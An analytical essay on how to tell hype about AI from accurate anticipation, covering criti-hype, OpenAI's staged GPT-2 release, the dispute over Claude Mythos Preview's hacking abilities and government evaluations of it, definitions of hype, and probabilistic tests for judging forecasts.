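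### How AI specialists handle their own promises

Galanos drew on 14 of the interviews to study what specialists thought about promises. One specialist, whom he calls Aaron Auticous, said it was unfair to treat the famous forecasts by AI's founders as predictions. Auticous called them "motivational statements", meant to make people want to join in, and said qualifying them would have weakened their effect.

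This is close to the symmetrical view, since it judges a forecast by its effects. It may also fairly describe what the founders intended. But a funder who hears that a machine will be world chess champion within ten years can reasonably take it as a prediction. If we don't count such a statement as wrong when the date passes and it hasn't happened, we shouldn't credit its author with foresight when it comes true.

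Other interviewees described pressure to exaggerate. One, who worked on robots and virtual environments, said that researchers "have to overpromise or they don't get funded". She gave the example of a psychologist who wanted to use a small desktop robot with autistic children in schools. His technical colleagues warned him not to promise speech recognition, because it did not yet work on children's voices. But the reviewers who decided whether his proposal could go forward were social scientists who did not know what was feasible, and they wanted him to promise speech recognition.

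This is only one person's account, but it is more useful for judging hype than many longer case studies. The exaggeration came from the people handing out opportunities, as one would expect from the theory. The technical staff knew what the software could do, so they could recognise the exaggeration without waiting to see how the project turned out.

The interviews also show how researchers adapt to fashion. In the 1980s a British government programme funded AI under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems", because AI still had a bad reputation. Researchers hated the name, one of them recalled, "but we still took the money". Another interviewee, a construction engineer, complained that reviewers now rejected proposals for traditional machine learning because it wasn't called AI. Galanos concludes that hype moves from one group to another, often under a new name, and that the idea of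 AI winters hides how much work continued between periods of hype.

Another interviewee had tried to sell an AI-run investment fund in 2007 and 2008, and found even wealthy investors very hard to persuade. About ten years later, he said with some exaggeration, anyone with AI in their business plan could get money "at the drop of a hat". Changed expectations explain why the money was easier to get, but the expectations had changed for a reason. According to the interviewee who remembered the quiet years of neural networks, systems could suddenly "demonstrate some really clever things".

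Being wary of hype did not make the specialists good forecasters. One interviewee worried that disappointed customers could bring on another AI winter. Auticous expected a slowdown, partly because driverless cars would come later than the industry had said. He was right about the cars, but GPT-3 appeared within a few years and progress in language models sped up. Galanos relied mainly on people with at least 20 years' experience because they could compare several rounds of hype. That experience is useful for a history, but it included the slumps, so these people may have been readier than younger researchers to expect another one.

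### Three ways to repair the theory

One repair is to restrict the theory to the effects of expectations. Sociologists would study who believed a promise, what they did because of it, and which other projects lost funding as a result. This would be consistent and would treat kept and broken promises alike. But they would have to stop calling anything hype in the sense of exaggeration, and stop suggesting that the field's case studies show how often promises fail. They also could not explain why one well-funded project worked and another didn't.

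Another repair is to add technical resistance, meaning the ways machines, materials or mathematics fail to do what people want, however strongly people believe they will. The proof about exclusive or is a clear example, because no amount of money could have made a single-layer perceptron solve the problem. Adding resistance lets sociologists explain why equal support can lead to different results. To stay symmetrical, they would also have to ask what made the obstacles smaller or easier to overcome in the successes.

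If the only evidence of technical resistance is that a project failed, saying that it failed because of resistance explains nothing. Sociologists would need to identify the obstacle independently of the failure, preferably beforehand, as the psychologist's colleagues did with children's voices. They would have to learn the technology or work with people who know it, which makes case studies slower and more expensive.

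Pollock and Williams describe a possible shortcut, the "trajectory of evidence". Industry analysts meet a start-up repeatedly and check whether its evidence becomes more concrete each time. One analyst told a start-up that nobody he had asked at the large technology company it claimed as a partner had heard of it. The start-up came back with evidence of joint pitches and publicity material, and the analysts began to take it more seriously. They had caught a weak claim early, but the new evidence concerned the partnership rather than whether the product worked, so a start-up can get better at satisfying analysts without getting closer to keeping its promise.

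The third repair is to pair the theory with scored forecasts. Sociologists could then measure whether a group of promises was too optimistic, and by how much, counting the kept promises as well as the broken ones. They could also detect excessive pessimism, which is easy to miss with a theory built on disappointments. Sociology could in turn add information that scores alone can't provide, because an interviewer can find out whether a researcher privately believed a promise or made it because a reviewer had asked for it.

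But scoring works only for promises with a date and a clear test, and many of the most influential promises have neither. It also takes time, so the first results may come long after the money has been spent. And if many people believe a forecast, it may change what they fund and so affect whether it comes true. A pessimistic forecast about neural networks made in 2005 might have scored well for several years partly because funders agreed with it.

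## Do critics of AI amplify the claims they attack?

Critics of AI can amplify the claims they attack, because anyone who warns that a product is dangerously powerful also tells people that it is powerful. But this spreads hype only if the product lacks that power or nobody has good evidence for it. If the power is real, the warning is accurate, even if it helps the company sell the product.

### Vinsel and criti-hype

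Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in his 2021 essay "You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype". It means criticism that depends on hype and adds to it. When a company says its product will transform the world, this kind of critic accepts the claim and argues only that the change will be terrible. Vinsel compared such critics to people who take start-ups' press releases and cover them with hellscapes. Their criticism can make the claim more persuasive, because readers who would discount a company's boast may believe it when it comes from the company's opponents.

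Vinsel's main examples concern social media. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff argued that companies such as Google and Facebook record what people do, sell predictions of what they will do next, and increasingly steer their behaviour to make the predictions come true. The Netflix film *The Social Dilemma* (2020) dramatises this with a teenager whose phone is run by three men in a control room, while former employees of technology companies describe the power of the products they helped build. Vinsel objected that both the book and the film largely take this power on trust. A company that sells advertising has an incentive to tell its clients that it can change people's behaviour. The writer Cory Doctorow makes the same complaint about the "mind-control ray" that he says Mark Zuckerberg keeps "flogging to investors" (quoted in Belshaw, *Criti-hype, a term I find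 both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*).

In a 2012 experiment that Zuboff discusses, Facebook showed a large group of users fewer of their friends' positive posts for a week. The share of positive words in what those users wrote fell by about 0.1 percentage points. Facebook could detect this change only because the experiment covered about 689,000 people. An effect this small is very far from mind control, though it doesn't show that targeted advertising never works. Zuboff also objects that companies take people's data without asking, and that objection would stand even if the advertisements had no effect.

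Vinsel later gave critics advice on choosing topics, which Neil Selwyn summarises in Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*. Vinsel complained that researchers who say they care about suffering often study inventions that hardly anyone uses, partly because hyped inventions attract citations, book contracts and grants. He advised them to start with what hurts people now, such as bad housing or insecure work, and only then ask what part technology plays. Selwyn's example from his own field is software that monitors students during online exams, which provoked many angry articles in the pandemic even though most universities never adopted it.

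### Doom as advertising

People soon applied the idea to AI. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. Many critics concluded that the warning was free advertising, because a technology powerful enough to end humanity would also seem powerful enough to be useful to businesses. Vice introduced a podcast episode with Vinsel by listing AI among the technologies that could supposedly ruin us all, and added, "At least … that's what people tell you when they're selling something."

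In *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, the Swiss sociologist Audétat (2022) tries to explain why gloomy stories about AI spread so well. People have limited time to read and watch things, but the supply keeps growing, so everyone who wants money or support for a technology has to compete for attention. From the late 1990s, promoters did this by promising that science would cure cancer and stop ageing. These promises eventually became too optimistic to believe. Around 2010, Audétat argues, promoters turned to "disruption", because a dark future was both more gripping and more credible.

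Audétat's main example is a 2013 study by two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who rated 702 occupations and estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation. A headline turned this into "47% of all jobs will be automated by 2034". In 2017 a pupil of about 16 told Audétat that machines would soon do everything and that what he was learning at school would be useless. A 2014 report from the Pew Research Center, in which experts expected new jobs to make up for those lost, got almost no attention. Audétat thinks this was because it had no striking figure.

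This explanation of why the 47% figure spread is plausible, but Audétat did not measure how either story spread. One famous study and one neglected one are also not enough to show that the famous one spread because it was gloomy. A number as simple as 47% might have spread just as well if it had been good news.

Audétat's article also contains a small case of criti-hype. He writes that malpractice by Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained millions of Facebook users' data, played a role in the Brexit referendum. The firm had boasted of its power to sway voters. Britain's data-protection regulator examined the firm's files and reported in 2020 that Cambridge Analytica had not worked on the referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries, and that it had mostly used well-known methods.

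### The premise that carries the argument

The charge of criti-hype can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. A company claims that its technology has a powerful ability.
2. A critic accepts the claim and warns of the harm the ability could do.
3. The warning leads more people to believe in the ability, and the company gains from this.
4. The technology lacks the ability, or nobody has good evidence that it has it.
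5. Therefore, the critic is spreading hype.

The charge depends mostly on the fourth premise, which people who make the charge often leave out. Suppose a drug company boasts that its new painkiller is 50 times stronger than morphine, and a doctor warns that a drug so strong could easily kill people. The doctor has confirmed the company's claim and may even have brought it customers. The warning is a public service if the drug really is that strong, but if the pills are made of sugar, it only advertises them for the company.

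The third premise is also less certain than it sounds. Vinsel did not measure whether Zuboff's book raised readers' opinion of Facebook's advertising, and a frightening book can lead to new laws as easily as it can attract new customers.

A critic can avoid the second premise by saying "if this works, it will be dangerous". This is honest, but it may still amplify the claim. Audétat reports that scholars worried that in nanotechnology, a funded study of the ethics of an implausible machine could make the machine seem more plausible.

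Vinsel's advice on choosing topics doesn't depend on the fourth premise. Even if an invention works, a researcher may do more good by studying bad housing. But that argument is about priorities and can't show that a warning is false.

A warning about AI can be right about what a system can do and still exaggerate the harm the system will cause, as OpenAI's first famous warning did.

### GPT-2, 2019

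In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, but released only a version less than a tenth the size of the full model. It was worried that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others. Newspapers reported that the model was too dangerous to release. Many researchers were scornful, and Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University titled his blog post on the affair "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues".

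GPT-2 could write fluent paragraphs, which was new and easy to verify from the samples. It was much less clear whether the model could deceive people on a large scale. The best-known sample, a news report about unicorns that spoke English, took the model ten tries.

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also published a survey by Cornell University researchers, in which people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10 and that of the version half its size, which was already public, at 6.72. So by then, withholding the full model was preventing very little.

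In August, two researchers from Brown University had trained and released their own copy of the full-size GPT-2, and no flood of fake news followed in the months before OpenAI released the original. This suggests that OpenAI's caution was not the reason there was no misuse. The newspapers' version was hype because the danger was unproven, even though the model's ability was real. OpenAI was more careful in its own statement, calling the decision an experiment and admitting that it might be wrong.

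OpenAI gained from the attention. In March 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. The critics were right to notice this, but their better argument was that the model wasn't good enough to do much damage. That argument didn't hold for later, better models, and within a few years websites full of machine-written articles were common.

### Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

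On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not put its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale because it was too good at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company gave the model to large companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 further organisations, so that they could repair their software before others had similar tools. It warned that the consequences for economies and national security "could be severe".

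Commentators immediately disagreed about Anthropic's Mythos announcement. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Willison (2026) supported the restriction. An expert quoted by Marcus in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* thought the announcement "smells overhyped", mainly because outsiders couldn't test the model and didn't know how much people had helped it. That objection was fair at the time, but Marcus added that AI doesn't have to be generally intelligent to cause harm. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcaster Wiblin, whose explainer video some people had found alarmist, put the odds that the model's abilities had been overstated at "50/50".

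#### What independent testers found

The fourth premise was testable here, and a government body tested it within two weeks. The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a small company's network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, involving industrial equipment. In May the institute reported that a newer version of the model had completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten.

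These networks were easy targets because no staff defended them and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The institute said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

Sceptics found their best evidence in the same institute's tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon performed about as well as Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and OpenAI had put it on sale without any catastrophe. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI examined the dispute using all the public evidence it could find. It attributed the apparent tie partly to some comparisons having used an early version of Mythos Preview, and to some tests being too easy for both models to reveal a difference.

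Epoch AI split Anthropic's claim into two parts, one of which was about exploiting weaknesses, or using known flaws to break into systems. Across roughly 15 benchmarks of this ability, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval of three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). Both models were clearly ahead of the trend, but the intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between them is uncertain.

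The evidence was less clear on discovering weaknesses, which means finding flaws that nobody knew about. The number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had given away up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

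So Anthropic was right about exploitation, the ability that worries defenders most, but may have overstated the other ability. Epoch AI concluded that the model's hacking abilities "aren't just 'hype'". Someone who had called the whole warning criti-hype in April would have been wrong about exploitation.

#### What happened next

GPT-5.5's similar score makes Mythos Preview look less special, but it fits very well with Anthropic's forecast that such abilities would soon spread. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* records that in the summer the institute found that models anyone can download were only four to seven months behind the best private ones at hacking. The institute had itself underestimated the pace of progress. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened this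 to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the new trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

In December the institute reported on a much harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Two newer OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026). *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out that the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The results show that the general warning about where the technology was heading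 was sound, but because they concern OpenAI's models, they can't show that Anthropic described its own accurately in April.

The predicted harm has been slower to arrive. In September software makers were issuing repairs at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By late November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with cheap, widely available models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). They were not finding new flaws on a large scale, which was what Anthropic had feared most. The early repairs may have prevented some of that, but nobody can yet say how much.

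### Who gains from alarm?

OpenAI's Sam Altman accused Anthropic of using warnings of doom as advertising. According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he called the restriction on Claude Mythos "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to telling people that you have built a bomb, are about to drop it on them, and "will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". OpenAI had faced much the same accusation over GPT-2.

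The comparison has the money going in the wrong direction, because Anthropic was giving away $100 million worth of use. But free samples are also a way to find customers. Anthropic's announcement included the prices participants would pay once the credits ran out, and many participants were among the richest companies in the world. A company that warns of danger may also gain influence over government rules, and strict rules can be harder on smaller rivals.

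Alarm can also hurt a company. Anthropic kept its strongest model off general sale while OpenAI was selling a competitor. Frightened governments may restrict a product, and frightened customers may avoid it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic expected to gain or lose overall. Knowing would not settle what the model could do, because a company can profit from fear of a real danger, as smoke alarm makers do.

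Altman had an interest too, since he was arguing for broader releases and sold a rival product. In August OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the level it calls critical. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that Astra had reached critical hacking abilities, a stronger claim than OpenAI had made. A news report can therefore amplify a company's warning without anyone intending to advertise. Tests in December made the stronger claim much more believable.

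### Dismissing a warning by its label

People can also use the word "criti-hype" to dismiss a warning without examining it. Vice's remark about people who are selling something doesn't fit everyone who warns about AI. Geoffrey Hinton signed the 2023 statement on extinction weeks after leaving Google, and Yoshua Bengio, another signatory, is a university professor. The NCSC has no AI model to sell, and it warned about AI hacking in December in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It would be strange to call that warning marketing for OpenAI, though the NCSC, like other government agencies, has a budget to defend. Its view also isn't wholly independent of the institute's, because it had advised on the institute's harder tests.

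Anyone who calls a warning criti-hype is claiming that the technology's ability is missing or unproven, and needs evidence for that claim. In early April, critics could reasonably call Anthropic's claim unproven because there were no outside tests. By the end of the month, they no longer could on that basis, at least for attacks on weakly defended networks.

A company that wants to avoid safety rules benefits if lawmakers believe its product is too weak to do much harm. A critic who insists the product is only a toy therefore helps that company, just as an alarmed critic helps one that wants to look powerful.

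Vinsel's advice, to start where the pain is, has a similar weakness when a danger is new but real. Researchers who applied it strictly to AI and hacking would have waited until about September 2026, when the NCSC began to see the attacks increase. By then, defenders who took the April warning seriously had been repairing their software for five months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that some large companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update.

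## How can hype be told from accurate anticipation?

To tell hype from accurate anticipation, we have to compare a speaker's confidence with the evidence available at the time. The outcome alone isn't enough to judge by, because a reckless guess sometimes turns out right and a careful forecast wrong. The evidence can also change quickly, as it did within two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

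### Three definitions of hype

*Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, by the philosopher of science Intemann (2022), gives the most detailed definition. For Intemann, people hype a technology when they exaggerate its benefits, or the evidence for them, in a way that obscures the risks or invites conclusions that the evidence so far doesn't support. They can do this without saying anything false. For example, in 2016 *The Washington Post* ran a story about an experimental stem-cell treatment, with a headline about a stroke patient who could walk again. The article explained that the trial had only 18 patients and could test only whether the treatment was safe, but a reader could still easily conclude that the treatment worked.

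If a large trial later showed that it does work, the story would still have been hype by Intemann's definition, because nobody had that evidence in 2016.

In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, which discusses AI researchers' own part in hype, Thais (2024) applies the word to any claim about AI's performance or abilities that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. By this definition, even a true claim can be hype. For example, Thais calls it "entirely possible" that language models will soon replace human writers in many fields, but finds little support for that prediction in what researchers have shown the models can do.

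This standard is too strict for forecasts. Thais accepts empirical support only from reproducible experiments whose results hold outside the original setting, and theoretical support only from a proof. Nobody can experiment on a machine that doesn't exist yet. When OpenAI extended its scaling curve to estimate how well GPT-3 would predict text, it had no proof and had never tested a model that large, so the definition, read strictly, would count a good forecast as hype. The definition also ignores how confident the speaker is. The same evidence can support "this might work" without supporting "this will work."

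Placani (2024), in *Anthropomorphism in AI*, defines hype as the misrepresentation and over-inflation of AI's capabilities and performance. Taken literally, this definition excludes true claims. But Placani also distinguishes two mistakes people make when they attribute human qualities to other things, a habit called anthropomorphism. They may get the facts wrong, as when someone says that their car is angry, or draw a conclusion from too little evidence, as when someone decides that a robot is friendly because it waved.

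A conclusion drawn from too little evidence can still be true. Someone who read GPT-2's story about talking unicorns in 2019 and concluded that such systems would prove famous theorems within eight years would have been right, but for a very bad reason. If we treat hype as drawing conclusions from too little evidence, a claim that came true can be hype under all three definitions.

### Warrant and outcome

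Philosophers call the support that evidence gives to a claim its warrant. Warrant and outcome can come apart in either direction.

| | Came true | Did not come true |
|---|---|---|
| Well supported at the time | OpenAI's estimate of GPT-3's loss, based on smaller models | Rémi Coulom's guess in May 2014 that a computer might need ten years to beat a top Go professional |
| Poorly supported at the time | The claim in July 2025 that the olympiad medals proved AI would soon succeed at research mathematics | Tesla's claim in 2016 that its cars had all the hardware they needed to drive themselves |

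Hype means stating more confidence than the evidence then supported, so both claims in the bottom row are hype. Unwarranted dismissal is also overconfidence, but in the belief that something won't work or won't happen soon.

Suppose the evidence about an invention supports a 30% chance of success. An engineer who tells investors 90% is hyping it, and a critic who says 2% is dismissing it without good reason. Out of 100 such inventions, about 30 will succeed. The engineer can point to those 30 successes and the critic to the 70 failures, though both misjudged the odds every time. Their average Brier scores, where lower is better, would be about 0.57 and 0.29, while someone who always said 30% would score 0.21.

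In a 2024 paper criticising hype, Thais is too dismissive of driverless vehicles. The paper states, citing a 2019 source, that only a handful of prototypes had been tested on public roads and that safe, reliable driverless vehicles were not imminent. By 2024 Waymo had been giving driverless rides to the public for more than three years. Thais was right to criticise Elon Musk for calling self-driving "almost" a solved problem in 2015, but the paper's account of the technology was badly out of date.

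Intemann uses another word, "alarmism", for exaggerating risks and uncertainties. For AI, this combines two faults that are better kept separate. One critic may exaggerate how much damage a powerful system will do, which usually requires believing the company's claims about its product. Another may exaggerate the doubts about whether the system works at all, and usually rejects those claims.

#### Whose evidence?

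A speaker often knows more than the audience. IBM's executives had internal reports that undercut what they were telling hospitals, and Anthropic had test results for Mythos Preview that no outsider could check on the day of the announcement. It is fair to judge speakers by what they knew or could easily have found out. Listeners have less evidence, so they can reasonably doubt a claim even when the speaker had good reason to make it.

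Intemann thinks some exaggeration may be acceptable in grant proposals because the reviewers are experts who can judge the science for themselves. That depends on whether the reviewers know the relevant technology. The reviewers who wanted a psychologist to promise speech recognition for a classroom robot did not know that the technology failed on children's voices.

Intemann also argues that evidence alone can't show whether someone has exaggerated, because people have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how harmful a mistake would be. In 1998 the biologist Patricia Hunt discovered that BPA, a chemical used in plastic bottles, was damaging the eggs of her laboratory mice. She campaigned against it before anyone had shown that it harmed people, and the plastics industry called her an alarmist. Intemann suggests that weak evidence may be enough when babies are drinking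 from the bottles.

This is a good reason to act on a 10% chance of harm, but it doesn't justify calling the chance 90%. Someone who says that a risk is small but too serious to accept isn't exaggerating. But people usually speak without numbers, and then Intemann's point is hard to avoid. Whether a drug with a one-in-five chance of working is "promising" depends on how ill the patient is and what other treatments are available.

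### Tests to apply before the outcome

A claim is much easier to judge if it includes an outcome that outsiders can check and a date by which to check it. Its terms must also have a fixed meaning. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) coined "glosslighting" in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* for using a familiar term to suggest one thing while keeping a narrow technical definition to retreat to. They point out that people can do this without meaning to deceive.

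*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes a method that gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. The researchers explicitly left open whether the model is "actually 'reasoning'", but an investor who reads only the title may expect much more than written-out steps. A claim that the model will solve 80% of a set of unseen problems by a certain date can't later be given a weaker meaning. Critics need to be equally specific, since "hitting a wall" can mean that all progress has stopped or only that one route won't lead to general intelligence.

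The speaker should also give a probability. "Could" covers everything from 1% to 99%, so listeners have to guess what the speaker means, and enthusiasts and sceptics will guess differently. Giving a number also protects careful forecasters, because someone who said 60% and was wrong hardly exaggerated, unlike someone who said "certain".

Another test is whether the prediction rests on a mechanism that would produce the promised result, or on a measured trend. The measurements must concern the right thing. Thais cites a 2019 study which found that BERT, an early language model, had done well on a test of understanding arguments by exploiting accidental statistical cues in the questions. A steady rise in such scores would have shown only that models were getting better at spotting the cues. Thais also mentions a hospital program for predicting sepsis. Its maker had reported good performance,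 but outside auditors found that it missed most cases.

#### How many attempts failed?

A list of successes is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. OpenAI described its ten mathematical results of August 2026 as a selection and, according to Willison, put the computing cost of each at less than $2,000. If all ten attempts worked, the average cost per solution was less than $2,000. If ten of 1,000 attempts worked, and the failures cost as much as the successes, the average rises to as much as $200,000 when the failures are included.

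OpenAI had been more open in February, when it published its attempts at all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge that leading experts had written to test AI on research mathematics. OpenAI hadn't chosen the problems, so readers didn't have to wonder which ones it had left out. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company thought at least five of its proofs were probably correct, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

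OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* also disclosed that for some problems people had picked the best of a few attempts, and that the process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation. Picking the best attempt can raise the success rate a lot. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, the chance that at least one of four tries succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. An expert who can recognise a correct proof benefits from the extra tries, but for a user who can't, the relevant figure is still 20%.

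Omissions can mislead people even when every statement is accurate. Intemann describes news stories about athletes who had injections of platelet-rich plasma, a blood product, for their injuries. Most of the journalists did not say that science supported the treatment, but they quoted athletes who praised it and did not mention that clinical trials had found little evidence that it works.

#### The speaker's record

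A speaker's past forecasts help us judge a new one if we count the failures and the forecasts concern the same kind of question. Geoffrey Hinton's record with neural networks, for example, was a good reason to listen to him about using them to read X-rays, but not about hospital staffing.

It also helps to know what the speaker will lose by being wrong. People usually consider only what a speaker will gain, and often conclude that a company's claims about its own product are worthless or even probably false. A simple calculation shows why that conclusion goes too far.

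### How much should an interested speaker move us?

Suppose 100 start-ups are each developing a product, and we know from experience that about 20 of the products will work. An eager promoter announces success for 90% of the products that work and for 60% of those that don't. That makes 18 true announcements and 48 false ones, 66 in all. An announcement therefore raises the chance that a product works from 20% to 18/66, or about 27%, so we learn little from it.

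A more careful promoter also announces success for 90% of the products that work, but for only 10% of those that don't. This promoter makes 18 true announcements and eight false ones, so an announced product has a 69% chance (18/26) of working.

The eager promoter's announcement still raised the probability slightly. It could lower the probability only if the promoter announced success for a larger share of the products that don't work than of those that do. A biased source is therefore weak evidence, but its bias is not evidence that the claim is false. Someone who hears a company praise its own product and thinks "they would say that" has good reason to stay close to 20%, but not to drop to 5%. The eager promoter's silence would be a much better reason to lower the estimate, since only two of the 34 unannounced products work, or about 6%.

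The same arithmetic applies to critics. Suppose a critic dismisses 90% of the products that don't work and 60% of those that do. If 20 out of 100 products work, the critic dismisses 84, including 12 that work. A dismissal from this critic should therefore lower the probability that a product works only from 20% to 14%.

A penalty for being wrong can make a promoter more careful. Suppose an announcement brings a company $10 million, but the company must pay a penalty if the claim proves false. With a penalty of $5 million, the company profits even by announcing a product that is certain to fail. With a penalty of $50 million, it profits on average only if the chance of failure is below 20%. The penalty also has to come soon enough to matter, because a promoter who expects to leave the company within five years has little to fear from a forecast that fails in ten.

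Nobody knows the real percentages for OpenAI, IBM or any well-known critic, so the calculation can't show exactly how much to trust them. It does show that we would need to know how often each one's confident claims turn out to be false rather than true.

### Five claims

The table applies the tests to five well-known claims, using what people could have known when each was made.

| | Watson will transform cancer care | Hinton on radiologists, 2016 | The scaling laws, 2020 | "Hitting a wall", 2022 | OpenAI's October 2026 release |
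|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable outcome and date | Vague, no date | Yes: five years, perhaps ten | Yes: a model's loss, as soon as someone trains it | No: neither the wall nor a date defined | Yes: the proofs were already public |
| Stated probability | None | None; "completely obvious" | None, but an exact formula | None; "may" in the text | None for each paper |
| Mechanism or trend | A quiz-show win, with no results from patients | Strong for images, absent for jobs | A steady trend over a huge range of computing | Studies in which bigger models still faltered | Full computer-checked proofs for 42% of results |
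| Failures and limits disclosed | No | He allowed that it might take ten years | Yes: the trend must flatten in the end | The essay covered little else | Yes, though not how OpenAI chose the problems |
| Speaker's record | Good at quizzes, none in medicine | Excellent on neural networks, none on hospitals | Short | Similar warnings in 2012 and 2018 | Mixed |
| Loss if wrong | Small at first, while sales continued | Some reputation | The cost of training GPT-3 | Small | Embarrassment within days |
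| Verdict | Hype | Reasonable on single findings, hype on the profession | Accurate anticipation | Text defensible, title an unwarranted dismissal | Well supported where a computer had checked the proof |

We can't simply add up the tests that each claim passes. Hinton gave a deadline, which IBM's sellers did not, but he had no better grounds for his advice about training. He deserves some credit for the deadline because it made it easier for others to find out that he was wrong.

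The verdict on the scaling laws applies only to their predictions of a model's loss. Investors had little support for their hope that bigger models would gain new abilities, though it came true. The scaling laws paper also gave advice on model size that appeared well supported but was wrong.

The October release is a claim about finished work rather than a forecast, but outsiders still had to decide how much to believe before they could read 722 manuscripts. OpenAI helped them decide. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company warned of possible problems in results without a computer-checked version, promised to fix them quickly, and said it would keep every earlier version public. The company also identified two results that had not followed its standard procedure, including one that a person had edited for readability. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI announced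 the three withdrawals itself, less than 24 hours after the release.

A week earlier, an independent group of mathematicians advising OpenAI had asked AI laboratories to publish the prompts, time and computing behind each result. OpenAI gave only an average across the results for the computing. Readers on 6 October therefore had good reason to trust the proofs that a computer had fully checked, but should have waited before trusting the rest as much.

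### The effect of knowing the outcome

Anyone who fills in such a table today knows how most of the claims turned out. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments in which people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some that the British had won, others that the Gurkhas had, and others nothing. He then asked how likely each outcome had been, given only the events they had read about. People rated an outcome as more likely if he had told them it happened.

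Judgements about AI are open to the same hindsight bias. It now seems obvious that winning a quiz show prepared Watson poorly for treating cancer. If Watson had succeeded, it might seem just as obvious that a machine able to search millions of pages in seconds would outdo a busy doctor.

An analyst can reduce hindsight bias by giving raters only material published before the claim, removing the speaker's name, and asking how likely the claimed result was. This would work for an obscure promise about warehouse robots, but it would work badly for claims about ChatGPT, which raters would recognise at once.

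A simpler precaution is to judge claims before their outcomes are known and to record the judgments. In late 2026 Tesla's head of AI expected customers' cars to drive without supervision around the second quarter of 2027. The predicted outcome and date are fairly clear, and Tesla's robotaxis provide some evidence that it is possible. But the company has been missing its dates for this since 2017 and has faced few consequences, so the forecast looks overconfident. An analyst who records that judgment now may turn out to be wrong, but can't be accused of hindsight in July 2027.

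### How could an analyst draw a fair sample?

The five claims in the table are all famous, so they can illustrate the tests but can't show how often people hype AI.

Some researchers have tried to measure hype by counting how often news stories mention benefits and risks. Intemann explains why this works poorly, using a study of North American coverage of the gene-editing method CRISPR. In the study, 61.4% of articles discussed risks, concerns or uncertainties, and the researchers thought such coverage might lead to more balanced policy. But 83% of the articles discussed medicine, while only 26.3% discussed animals and 20.2% plants, though useful applications were closer in farming. Many of the worries were about "designer babies", a remote prospect. An article on AI that mentioned both a cure for cancer and human extinction would look balanced by this count, even if there were no evidence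 for either.

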